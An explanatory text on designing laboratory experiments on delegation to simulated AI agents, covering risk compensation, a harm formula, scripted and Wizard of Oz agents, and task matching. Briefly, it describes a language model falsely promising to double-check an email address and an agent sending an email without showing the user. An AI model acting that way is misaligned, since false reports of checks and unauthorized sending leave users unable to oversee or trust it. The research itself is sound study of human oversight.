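# Designing laboratory experiments on delegation to simulated AI agents

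## The question a delegation experiment answers and the parts it needs

A delegation experiment is a laboratory study in which people hand tasks to an AI agent while the researcher controls what the agent does and randomly assigns its safeguards. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file, rather than only answering questions. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts agents with search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and leaves the user to authorize its actions. The experiment tests whether a safeguard changes what people delegate and how carefully they check it, and therefore whether harm falls by as much as the safeguard's engineering would suggest.

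*Delegation* is the participant's decision to give the agent a task instead of doing it by hand. Research on AI advice often uses the word differently. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish delegation from consultation, in which a person takes suggestions from the AI but keeps the final decision. They count participants as delegating when they accept the AI's output on a task the researchers set. In the experiments described here, the participant decides before the agent starts and can still check the work later. People decide separately whether to hand over a task and whether to check the work. Across the 392 trials of *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify in 58.7 percent, rejected the AI's help in 29.1 percent and delegated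 fully in 12.2 percent. Even in trials with high trust ratings, they kept control by verifying or rejecting about four times out of five.

A *safeguard* is a feature that designers add to prevent or limit harm from agent errors. It may be an approval prompt, an undo window lasting seconds or minutes, or an automatic checker that blocks actions it classifies as wrong.

How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone can undo it. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) note in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that a pending charge or a database write rolls back cleanly, but no protocol can make someone unread an email or retract a market price after competitors have reacted to it. *Inherent irreversibility* is how hard a task's effects are to undo without any safeguard. *Residual irreversibility* is how hard they are to undo with a safeguard in place. An undo window on outgoing email lowers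 residual irreversibility while the window is open but doesn't change inherent irreversibility.

### Why a test of the safeguard is not enough

Engineers can test a checker by running it on a collection of wrong actions and counting how many it stops. Even an accurate count doesn't measure how users behave. The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society makes a similar distinction for road safety. It uses a separate symbol for the "engineering" change in safety, which is the change expected if road users behave exactly as before. If engineers estimate that a new guardrail cuts a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10 percent, the engineering change is 10 percent, but the actual change also depends on how people drive along the guardrail.

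*Risk compensation* means taking more risk, or less care, because one believes that a safeguard is present. Users of an agent can do this by delegating riskier tasks or by checking less. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking less: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This user was responding to an agent that seemed competent, not to a safeguard, but a checker could plausibly have the same effect.

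The idea has a disputed history. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would trade the safety of better cars for more intense driving, and concluded that the 1968 US vehicle standards had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, calls his results erroneous. Hedlund's 2000 review, as summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found compensation in some contexts but not others. Hedlund named four conditions that matter: how visible the measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have over the situation. A well-advertised checker used by someone who saves time by delegating would seem to meet all four, which is a reason to look for compensation with agents but not evidence that it occurs.

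The size of a compensation effect matters as much as its existence. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) measures how much people compensate. In a field experiment with more than 4,500 street encounters in Paris, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimeters closer to a stranger who wore a mask. In virtual reality, 64 participants came 12 to 18 percent closer to a masked character. The paper then models contagion under deliberately extreme assumptions, with a mask that only halves the risk and a person who steps 15 centimeters closer because of it. Even then, the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection in the model.

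The basic design of such studies, varying a protective object and measuring behavior, is simple to copy. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) mounted an eye tracker on a helmet for some participants and on a baseball cap for others, and found that those wearing the helmet took more risks. The participants thought of the helmet as a mount for the tracker, though, so the result does not fit a definition that requires people to believe they are protected.

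A safeguard can also make people more careful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear during conversations with chatbots. Asked afterward about chatbot use without the warnings, 26 participants said they verified answers more than before the study, 17 about as much and two less. These are self-reports, and they concern chatbots that only answer rather than agents that act, but they are reason enough not to assume in advance whether a safeguard will make people more or less careful.

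For agents, the fullest statement of the worry comes from Bhatia and Neuman. They want every permission that an agent carries to include instructions for undoing what the permission allows, so that a broken chain of actions does not leave the user stranded. Under the heading "the paradox of safe recovery", they also warn that this proposal could backfire. Confirming every action wears users out, so once rollback is easy, developers may be tempted to let the agent act on a weaker guess about what the user wants and have the system quietly reverse the bad guesses. The developer gets a smoother product while someone else bears the consequences of the failures, which economists call moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman extend the worry to users in only one sentence, where they write that making the reversible steps easy to undo "fundamentally alters how agents and humans treat the irreversible parts".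 They have not measured this effect, which they call an "architectural hypothesis", and they list measuring it among the open problems. A delegation experiment can test the claim about users, but testing the one about developers would take a different study.

### The running example and the harm formula

The example used throughout is a session of ten rounds. In each round, the participant gets two tasks of equal length and pay. One has reversible effects, such as sorting files into folders, and the other has irreversible effects, such as emailing a customer. The participant delegates one task to the agent and does the other by hand. The agent makes a mistake in one round of ten. The safeguard is a checker that stops half of the agent's wrong actions, and only some participants work with it.

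Every participant delegates exactly ten tasks, so the checker can change which tasks people hand over but not how many. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, but it also means the example cannot detect people who would delegate more of everything.

The expected harm from the agent in a session is

H = Σ e(1 − c)(1 − v)L,

where the sum runs over the delegated tasks. Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the safeguard stops, *v* the chance that the participant catches an error that remains, and *L* the loss that nobody can recover. An engineering test of the checker yields *c*. The participant decides which tasks enter the sum and, by checking more or less, sets *v*. A rollback feature of the kind that Bhatia and Neuman discuss would work mainly through *L*.

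*L* is 1 for an irreversible task and 0 for a reversible one. Suppose participants without the checker delegate four irreversible tasks and catch half of the errors. Harm is then 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20. Because the agent errs once per session, this means one participant in five suffers a loss. The table adds cases with the checker and with different participant behavior. The behavioral figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

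| Checker | Irreversible tasks delegated | *v* | Expected harm *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Stops half of errors | 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Stops half of errors | 6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Stops half of errors | 4 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Stops half of errors | 6 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

If nobody changes their behavior, the checker halves the harm, as its engineering test would suggest. Riskier delegation alone cancels half of that gain, and laxer checking alone cancels a little less. Together they cancel all of it because their effects multiply. With 1.5 times as many irreversible tasks and 1.4 times as many missed errors, exposure is 2.1 times as high, slightly more than a checker that halves the errors can offset. A stronger checker's benefit would be harder to cancel. Even if participants delegated all ten irreversible tasks and checked nothing, harm would be 1 − *c*, so a checker that stops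 more than 80 percent of errors would keep harm below its starting level of 0.20.

The formula covers only what the agent does, but people also make mistakes in the tasks they keep. If they make more mistakes than the agent when emailing customers, handing over six such tasks instead of four could raise *H* but lower total harm. A researcher who wants to measure total harm therefore also has to record people's own errors.

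The multiplication also assumes that the checker's chance of stopping an error is independent of the participant's chance of catching it, so that one value of *v* fits both the errors the checker would stop and those it lets through. Real checkers may well stop the obvious errors first. Suppose that half of the agent's errors are obvious and participants catch 80 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and participants catch 20 percent. Without a checker, *v* averages 0.5. A checker that stops exactly the obvious half leaves only subtle errors, and *v* drops to 0.2 although every participant is as careful as before. Harm with four irreversible tasks is then 0.16 instead of the expected 0.10. A researcher who saw only the lower *v* would mistake it for risk compensation. A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem by randomizing which errors the checker stops.

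*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar formula and offers an explanation of why *v* might fall. In its model, a worker chooses how often to delegate and how hard to verify, and redoes the task after finding an error. A delegated task fails with probability (1 − p_a)(1 − φp_w), where p_a is the AI's success rate, φ is the chance of detecting an error and p_w is the worker's own success rate. If the worker always repairs the errors they detect, this equals *e*(1 − *v*). The model's independence assumption is that once the worker has found an error, the chance of fixing it does not depend on what the AI produced.

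In this model, the benefit of verifying is proportional to the AI's error rate, but a given level of verification takes the same effort however rare the errors are. A checker that halves the errors reaching the worker therefore also halves the benefit of looking for them. For example, suppose a worker has a verification reliability of 1 and an execution efficiency of 0.5 on the scales used by Huang and colleagues, with their default values for everything else. They do not report this case, but their formulas imply that the worker's best level of effort catches 58 percent of errors when the AI fails in 35 percent of tasks, and 40 percent when it fails half as often. Undetected errors fall by 29 percent, rather than the 50 percent expected if the worker's effort stayed the same. This result does not depend on bias or carelessness. The model also predicts sudden switches between always and never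 delegating, because one of the two is best for any given level of verification, and a small improvement in the AI can change which one. Experiments can test how closely real participants resemble this calculating worker.

### What published studies have measured

A limited search of arXiv and the open web found no published study that randomizes a safeguard and then measures which tasks people hand to an agent, though the search may have missed one. Most studies of agents fix the tasks and measure only how people review them. For instance, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission systems, but all 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, so nobody could respond to a system by delegating something riskier. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly observes that in the wider literature on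 trust in AI, the AI mostly assists with tasks that researchers selected.

Other experiments treat delegation as an outcome and vary something else. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants chose whether their own performance or an agent's would determine a third person's payment. The experimenters randomized whether the agent was a human or a machine of equal ability.

The study closest to the running example is *Delegating or Doing?* by Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026). They gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a content management system, which is software for running a website. One group worked by hand, one could also use an AI assistant, and one was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The researchers expected participants to use the assistant less when a task could destroy data, but found little sign of this. Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39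 messages per deletion task, about as many as per read-only task, and 0.25 per update task. The differences between types of task were not statistically significant (p = 0.086), while differences between people accounted for roughly half of the variation.

If that carried over to the running example, participants would delegate about five irreversible tasks out of ten with or without the checker, and any compensation would have to appear in their checking. But the evidence is thin. Dizon and colleagues call their count of messages coarse, since a careful user and a careless one can send the same number. They assigned people to groups in rotation at registration, gave everyone the tasks in the same order and did not vary any safeguards. They recommend putting confirmation steps, previews and reversible operations on the agent's side of the software. This is sensible if users do not restrain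 themselves, but the study does not show whether users would then restrain themselves even less.

### One session, from task choice to outcome

Before the first round, a random draw decides whether the participant works with the checker. Because this *assignment* is random, the researcher can attribute a later difference between the groups to the checker rather than to the kind of person who would choose to use one. Participants who have the checker also need to know about it, because they can't compensate for protection they don't know they have.

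The round opens with the two *tasks*, which have to match in everything except irreversibility. If the email takes longer to write than the files take to sort, people will delegate the email to save time, and their choice won't measure how they respond to risk. The participant's choice is the first of the *measures*. It is counted as the number of irreversible tasks delegated over ten rounds, which was four or six in the worked example.

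While the participant does the other task by hand, the *agent* does the delegated one. The agent is simulated, meaning the researcher controls its actions and errors. With a commercial product, the researcher would not control how often or where errors occurred, and two participants might face quite different agents. In one of the ten rounds, the agent makes a *seeded error*, which the researcher has placed at a known point. For example, it might address the email to the wrong customer, with no on-screen warning.

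Next, the *safeguard*, if there is one, either stops the email or lets it through. The participant can then inspect an email that gets through or release it unread. For an irreversible task, inspection has to come before the action takes effect, since catching a wrong email after it has been sent recovers nothing. The experiment measures *v* by recording whether the participant inspects the email and whether inspection exposes the error. Observations of *v* are scarce because each session contains only one error and the checker removes half of these errors, so many participants in the checker group never get the chance to catch one.

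At the end of the round, the researcher scores the outcome as a loss of 1 if a wrong email went out and 0 otherwise. In the *analysis*, the researcher compares average harm between the two groups and separates the difference by source. With the figures in the table, harm is 0.01 higher with the checker than without it. The checker's own work lowers harm by 0.10, but changes in what people delegate and how well they check raise it by 0.11.

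## Building the simulated agent

A simulated agent has to make the mistakes the researcher planned and still look like a working product. These requirements conflict because the more a participant can ask the agent to do, the less of its behavior the researcher can set in advance. The table compares five ways to build a simulated agent.

| Construction | What the researcher controls | What the participant can do | How it breaks |
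|---|---|---|---|
| Live model on a mock backend | The services and the model's instructions, but not its errors | Ask for anything the services support | The model errs in the wrong place or not at all |
| Fixed script | Every action, error and delay | Choose among the options in the script | The participant wants something the script lacks |
| Replay of a recorded agent | Which recording plays and when | Watch, pause and stop | The participant wants to correct the agent, not stop it |
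| Hidden human operator | The operator's instructions and tools | Ask for almost anything | The operator is slow, inconsistent or makes an unplanned mistake |
| Hybrid of talking model and acting script | Every action and error, but not the exact wording | Talk freely and act through the script's options | The model's replies contradict the script's actions |

### A live model on simulated services

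A mock backend uses small programs in place of the bank, the airline or the mail server. They respond to the agent as the real services would, without moving money or sending mail outside the laboratory. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) built such a backend and let OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo act on it for 248 participants. The six tasks included exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, the agent drew up a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action.

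The experiment used a 2 × 2 design that varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it, and whether they supervised its actions one at a time or the agent carried them out automatically. Participants who supervised could approve an action, send written feedback or replace the action with their own.

Involving people helped less than He and colleagues had expected, and the data did not support any of their four hypotheses. The agent completed 54 percent of tasks correctly with no involvement, 53 percent when participants supervised only the actions, 47 percent when they edited only the plan and 56 percent when they did both. These averages did not differ significantly. Editing helped a little with the currency plan, which combined two transactions into one step, but participants also damaged correct plans. In the alarm-setting task, editing the plan lowered the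 success rate from 95 to 75 percent when the agent then acted automatically. Supervising the actions clearly helped only with the trip, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and supervision raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent when the plan was unedited.

He and colleagues also conclude that plausible plans mislead people. They asked participants whether each plan could lead to a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3 to 27 percent of answers were calibrated. But the flawed plan for repaying the credit card led to a correct result 78 percent of the time without human help, so a participant who trusted it was usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated.

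The group with no involvement is the most useful one for someone building a testbed. Its 63 members could change neither the plan nor the actions, and they all seem to have started from the same plans. Even so, the agent booked the television repair correctly for 44 percent of them and incorrectly for the rest. The model's randomness probably caused the difference. Random assignment would balance such differences out on average, but the researcher would need more participants to detect the safeguard's effect despite the noise.

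The model's age limits what the results can show about current agents. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from early 2023 and is several generations old by 2026. Current models probably drop one of two actions much less often, so the success rates are out of date. The findings about people may last longer, but that isn't certain either. Someone who notices a missing transaction may overlook a subtler error, and users become warier of an agent that fails in half of its tasks than of one that fails in a twentieth. A newer model would create a different problem, because most participants might never see it make a mistake. The researcher could use a weaker model or instruct a strong one to fail, but neither guarantees a particular error in a particular round.

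### Scripts and recordings

A fixed script guarantees that every participant in a condition sees the same behavior, because the researcher writes the agent's actions and messages beforehand. The 18 actions that all of Yan's participants supervised came from such a script. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, but a person ran the script. Participants heard what they believed was an autonomous system's answer to each of 18 moral dilemmas before giving their own. A member of the research team was actually playing prerecorded messages in a synthetic voice, in a set order. Everyone in a condition therefore heard the same words, and the researchers could vary whether the AI gave a reason for its answer. Participants conformed more to answers that came with a sentence or two of reasoning than to answers without any.

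This script was hard to break because participants only listened and then answered, and had nothing to ask the AI. People who delegate a task are likely to have preferences about how the agent should do it, so a script for a delegation experiment also has to handle those.

A replay preserves what a real agent did. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, used replays to study dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people toward choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone on mock websites and supervised a video of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others. Tang and colleagues used recordings to avoid long waits and variation between a live agent's runs. Participants could pause the video as if the agent had asked for confirmation. They let it play to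 signal approval and skipped it to signal disagreement.

Participants watching a simulated agent on video cannot have it untick a box, so they can easily end up rejecting a whole task because they object to one step. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided dark patterns they had not noticed. The published procedure does not require them to finish skipped tasks by hand. Users who had to do the remaining work themselves might object less readily.

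A study of checking also needs recordings in which the agent goes wrong, because a careful agent leaves its supervisor little to catch. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator alone, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings show the same behavior, the participants' own judgment mattered mainly in those five. Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 tasks, but their percentages show a rise in ten, a tie at 100 percent in four and a fall in two. Avoidance of the pre-ticked box rose from 33 percent among people working alone to 80 percent among supervisors, while avoidance of an unnecessary account registration fell from 40 to 25 percent. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so neither change is precise.

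In the running example, that would take up to 40 recordings, since each of the ten rounds has two tasks and each task needs a correct and an incorrect version. This is feasible, but every change to the screen design would mean recording them again.

### Hidden operators

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person, known as the wizard, produces what participants take to be the machine's behavior. A wizard can understand requests that no programmer foresaw. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) used the method in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* to add a simulated AI called Alice to crews steering a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. An instructional video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art agent. The same experimenter, speaking through a voice changer, played Alice in all 12 teams, alongside two participants in each. These teams passed through fewer rings than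 ten teams of three participants, and Qin and colleagues attribute the gap to the presence of an AI teammate.

Their set-up does not isolate that cause. In the human teams, the third member was a beginner with a natural voice and a virtual reality headset, whereas Alice was a trained expert with an altered voice who played at a desktop monitor. The human teams also took part in a separate, earlier phase of the study. For a cleaner test, the same operator could play the same role in every team, with only half the teams believing the operator was an AI.

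In an experiment on safeguards, a wizard who knows which participants have the checker may unintentionally treat them differently. The simplest protection is to keep this information off the wizard's screen and let software apply the checker afterward.

The protocol for a wizard starts with a list of allowed replies. Researchers often let the wizard improvise in pilot sessions and then turn the logs into a script. They also have to limit what the wizard may react to. If the agent supposedly reads only typed text, a wizard who hears the participant sigh must ignore it, which people find hard.

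How much freedom to give the wizard depends on the study's purpose. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, explored how a voice agent might help engineers think through a design. Their wizard followed written guidelines but chose when to speak and how to phrase each message. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, left the wizard almost nothing to decide. Their participants selected an object by looking at it. The wizard, at a computer two meters behind them, followed their gaze on a monitor and started the matching program, which made the robot arm perform a movement the researchers had coded in advance. A delegation experiment needs a similarly constrained wizard, because an improvised sentence can make a participant more or less careful.

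Nine of the 20 researchers interviewed for *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) named delays caused by the wizard as a problem, more than named any other. In the robot arm study, reactions took between one and five seconds. That variation may not matter much in a usability test, but in an experiment with seeded errors, it could reveal the errors if the wizard takes longer to prepare a wrong action than a correct one. Wizards also get faster with practice, so participants in the last session meet a quicker agent than those in the first. Software can solve both problems by holding every reply until a fixed time has passed. That time has to be long enough for the slowest reply, and participants need some sign that the agent hasn't crashed. Gmeiner and colleagues had a button that played a sound to indicate processing.

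*Training.* One of the interviewed researchers admitted giving wizards no specific training beyond a few pilot runs. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), hidden programmers helped other programmers use an unfamiliar code library. New wizards got a briefing, examples from pilot sessions and up to 30 minutes to practice with the library and the messaging tool. The first author skipped this training and served as the wizard in ten sessions, and five other people shared the remaining sessions. This much training may be enough when wizards are meant to answer in their own way. When they are meant to be interchangeable, a better test of readiness is to show them the same recorded requests and see whether they pick the same replies.

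Some wizards make mistakes on purpose, and one interviewee described adding occasional errors to make the system seem real and the participant recover. Researchers have to forbid this in a delegation experiment because every extra error raises the error rate *e* by an unknown amount. Accidental errors do the same, so the wizard's software should log each action with its time and compare it with the action that the protocol required. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues had one accident, when the wizard selected the wrong mode and the robot stopped. They discarded the run and repeated it with a new participant who did not know the procedure. In a randomized experiment, discarding runs can bias the comparison if accidents are more common in one group. Researchers should therefore report how many accidents occurred in each group and show the results with and without those sessions.

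*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012), a review of 54 papers on human-robot interaction, proposes a checklist for reporting such studies. A paper should state how many wizards there were, who they were, how much training they had and whether they knew the hypothesis. It should also state what the wizards could recognize, how they could respond and how the researchers handled the wizards' deliberate and accidental errors. Other items include which parts of the machine ran on their own, what participants expected and whether the simulation convinced them.

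Fischer-Janzen and colleagues filled in the checklist as a table, which reports that the experimenter played the wizard and knew the hypothesis. The risk of bias remains, but readers can take it into account. A paper on safeguards should also report whether the wizard knew which participants had a safeguard.

### Requests that the script does not cover

Suppose a participant delegates the customer email and then types, "Make it friendlier." A live model or a hidden human operator (a "wizard") can revise the email, but a script that contains only one email can't. The script can refuse without revealing that it is scripted, because commercial software often refuses requests, but agreeing and then changing nothing would reveal it.

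The researcher can prevent many such requests by offering buttons and forms alongside a text box. When participants in the study by He and colleagues could supervise the agent's actions, they replaced an action through a form 445 times and sent written feedback 254 times. People still use the text box often enough that a script needs a way to respond to written feedback.

That answer can be a single fallback message, such as "I can't change that here. You can let me continue or take the task back." The script includes both of these options. Participants should read about the agent's limits before the session, so that the message sounds like a known restriction and not an evasion. The wording has to be identical in both groups, and the researcher should count how often each group sees it.

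SocratAIs, one of the agents that Gmeiner and colleagues tested, had a more elegant rule of responding to every request with a question. This rule covers any input, but the agent was meant to make people reflect on their decisions. In a delegation experiment, its questions might make participants check more carefully and so raise *v*, the chance that they catch an error. A plain refusal is safer because it gives participants less to think about.

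The hardest requests to handle are those about the seeded error itself. For example, the agent has addressed an email to the wrong customer, and the participant asks, "Did you use the right address?" If the agent answers yes, it discourages the participant from checking. If it corrects the address, it removes the seeded error. The fallback message would look odd, since any real agent could answer such a question. The best response is to open the email with the address visible and let the participant judge. The program then logs an inspection, because the participant has seen what an inspection would have shown.

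### The agent in the running example

The running example uses a hybrid agent, in which a language model handles the conversation and a script decides every action and error. He and colleagues used roughly the reverse, an agent that apparently started from fixed plans but chose its actions live.

The script takes the form of a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few listed states and moves to another only when a listed event occurs. Each round passes through up to five states, with delays chosen here for illustration:

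1. *Choose.* The screen shows the two tasks, and the participant delegates one of them.
2. *Work.* The agent works for 60 seconds while the participant does the other task by hand.
3. *Check.* The checker examines the result for two seconds. If it stops a wrong action, the round closes without a loss. In sessions without the checker, the program waits for the same two seconds.
4. *Review.* The participant inspects the result, releases it unread or takes the task back.
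5. *Close.* The program carries out any released action on a mock mail server or folder, records the outcome and starts the next round.

The delays are the same for both tasks and for correct and incorrect results. Participants therefore can't tell from the timing that something has gone wrong, and the checker doesn't lengthen the session.

What the agent produces in the second state comes from an outcome table, which the program writes and saves before the session starts. Three of its ten rows might look like this:

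| Round | Result if the participant delegates the files | Result if the participant delegates the email | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Let through |
| 6 | Invoice in another client's folder | Email addressed to another customer | Let through |
| 7 | Correct | Correct | Let through |

Each row needs a result for both tasks because nobody knows in advance which one the participant will delegate. In the error round, both results are wrong. If only the email were wrong, a participant who delegated the files would see no error, and the error rate would depend on the participant's choice.

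In the error round, a random draw with even odds decides whether the checker stops the error or lets it through. The table includes this decision even for participants who don't have the checker, though it has no effect in their sessions. The researcher can then compare how often each group caught the errors marked "let through", leaving out the rest. Because the marking is random, this comparison avoids the bias that arises when a checker stops the obvious errors first.

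The language model must not undermine this arrangement. It receives the participant's message, the task instructions and the name of the current state, but not the outcome table or the finished email, so it cannot point out a wrong address. It also has no access to the mail server, and only the participant's buttons and the program's timers can move the round forward. When the participant asks what the agent has done, the program bypasses the model and opens the record.

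A model that lacks the facts can still invent them. For example, it might reply that it will double-check the address before the email goes out. It would not do the check, but the participant might skip the inspection because of the promise. The model's instructions should rule out such promises, and before collecting data the researcher can send it a few hundred typical messages and read all the replies. If it still makes some promises, the researcher can have it choose from a list of approved replies instead of writing its own. This makes the conversation stiffer but gives the researcher control over the wording again.

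An action log records each change of state, its time and its cause, along with every message and every use of the fallback. After the session, a program compares the log with the outcome table. Any mismatch is a failure of the simulated agent. For example, if the table specifies a correct email in round 5 but the log shows a wrong address, the participant has faced two errors instead of one. The researcher should decide how to handle such cases before the first session, when nobody can know which decision would favor the checker.

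## Choosing tasks and scoring their irreversibility

The *task menu* is the set of tasks that participants choose from, and these should differ only in irreversibility. Dizon and colleagues draw on a framework by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, in which four factors shape people's willingness to hand a task to an AI: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Irreversibility is one kind of risk, so the researcher has to hold the other three factors constant. The tasks therefore need the same length, difficulty, tedium and pay, and the agent has to look equally good at all of them.

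The setting has to stay constant too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, but also on whether it fit the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where the agent was running. Every task on the menu should therefore belong to the same fictional job and use the same agent on the same fictional computer.

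### Why the tasks have to match

The website tasks that Dizon and colleagues used did not match in this way. Their six read-only tasks ranged from viewing the available roles to counting users by nationality, which is probably much more tedious by hand. In two of the three deletion tasks, participants had to find the item first. One of the three update tasks came at the start of the session, before anyone had used the assistant. Nobody can tell from these tasks whether participants turned to the assistant as often for deletions as for read-only tasks because they ignored the danger, or because they were wary of it but wanted help with the search.

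If emails take longer than filing, they do so in both groups, so the extra time alone can't produce a difference between the groups when the safeguard is randomly assigned. But it can still hide the safeguard's effect. If nine in ten participants already delegate the email to save time, adding a checker can't raise that share much.

A mismatch can also lead the researcher to the wrong explanation. If the emails are harder to get right as well as irreversible, participants with a checker may delegate more of them because they expect the checker to make up for the agent's weakness at hard tasks. The researcher would then attribute a real increase in harm to irreversibility when difficulty had caused it.

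Researchers can use a pilot study to match the tasks. A few dozen people from the same population do every candidate task by hand while the software records their times and mistakes. They also rate how tedious each task is and estimate how many out of 100 such tasks the agent would get right. The researchers then pair tasks that had similar results.

A second pilot can test the finished pairs with the irreversibility removed. Participants choose between the same files and the same email, but the email is saved to a drafts folder instead of being sent to the customer. If the tasks match, each should get about half the choices. If 70 percent of participants still delegate the email, something else about it attracts them. An even split is good evidence that the tasks match, but not proof, since two mismatches can cancel out.

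Two tasks are easiest to match when they involve the same work and differ only in the last step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly made scenarios such as planning an event more or less reversible by changing which hard-to-undo tools the agent could use. In an experiment with people, the agent could archive old photos in one task and erase them in the other.

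The reversible task should still change something. If the agent only looks up a fact, its error is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action, and the reversible and irreversible tasks then differ in more than reversibility. Suitable tasks may take some searching. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labeled 536 tools that agents can use. According to their draft labels, only 6 percent of the tools make changes that the user can fully undo, while 62 percent change nothing and 21 percent have irreversible effects.

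### Irreversibility, stakes, privacy and visibility

*Stakes* are how much harm an error does, *privacy* is how sensitive the information handled by the agent is, and *visibility* is whether other people notice what the agent did. Irreversible tasks often rank high on all three, but they don't have to.

| Property | Irreversible task that ranks low | Reversible task that ranks high |
|---|---|---|
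| Stakes | Erasing a blurred photo | Editing next month's payroll before anyone approves it |
| Privacy | Overwriting a public price list that has no backup | Sorting medical letters into folders |
| Visibility | Erasing a recording that nobody else uses | Changing the colors of a shared calendar |

Visibility is the hardest of these to separate from irreversibility because people can't unsee a change. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully undone only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on it. So a visible task can count as reversible only if it doesn't matter that people saw the change, as with the calendar colors.

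In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tried to vary privacy, stakes and reversibility in one set of tasks. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how the researchers labeled the tasks and the students' average ratings of the agent's success, their trust in it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

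| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
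| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email far more than before doing any other task. They also trusted it less with the email than with three of the other four tasks. These differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although most considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, which is users' regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorized, even if it made no mistake.

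Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility combined with visibility caused this reaction, and that stakes alone did not, because the submission check had the highest stakes but did not cause it. The submission check was called irreversible, but the agent only identified a file, and the student could verify the answer before submitting anything. The email was therefore the only irreversible task. It was also the only task that reached another person and the one in which students thought the agent did worst, and everyone did it second. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and recommend an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while holding stakes constant.

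Twenty students are enough to show that this group wanted much more control over the email, because the difference was so large, but too few for finer conclusions. The average trust rating of 3.10 has a margin of error of about 0.4. Ratings of supervision, transparency and the need to verify did not differ significantly between tasks, but a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. A larger sample would help with both problems, but it wouldn't show which property of the email mattered, because the study has only one such task. The study also measured attitudes, not choices, since every student had to delegate every task.

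### How published schemes classify actions

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies in detail what an agent's actions on a phone can do. In four workshops, 12 experts in language models, phone interfaces and AI safety revised the researchers' draft, which resulted in ten general categories. One covers what the user intends, such as communicating or buying something, and three cover the effects on the interface, the user and other people. Two cover an action's reversibility and what remains after the user reverses it. The other four cover whether repeating the action changes anything further, whether its effect depends on outside conditions, whether the user can verify that it worked and whether its effects are immediate or delayed.

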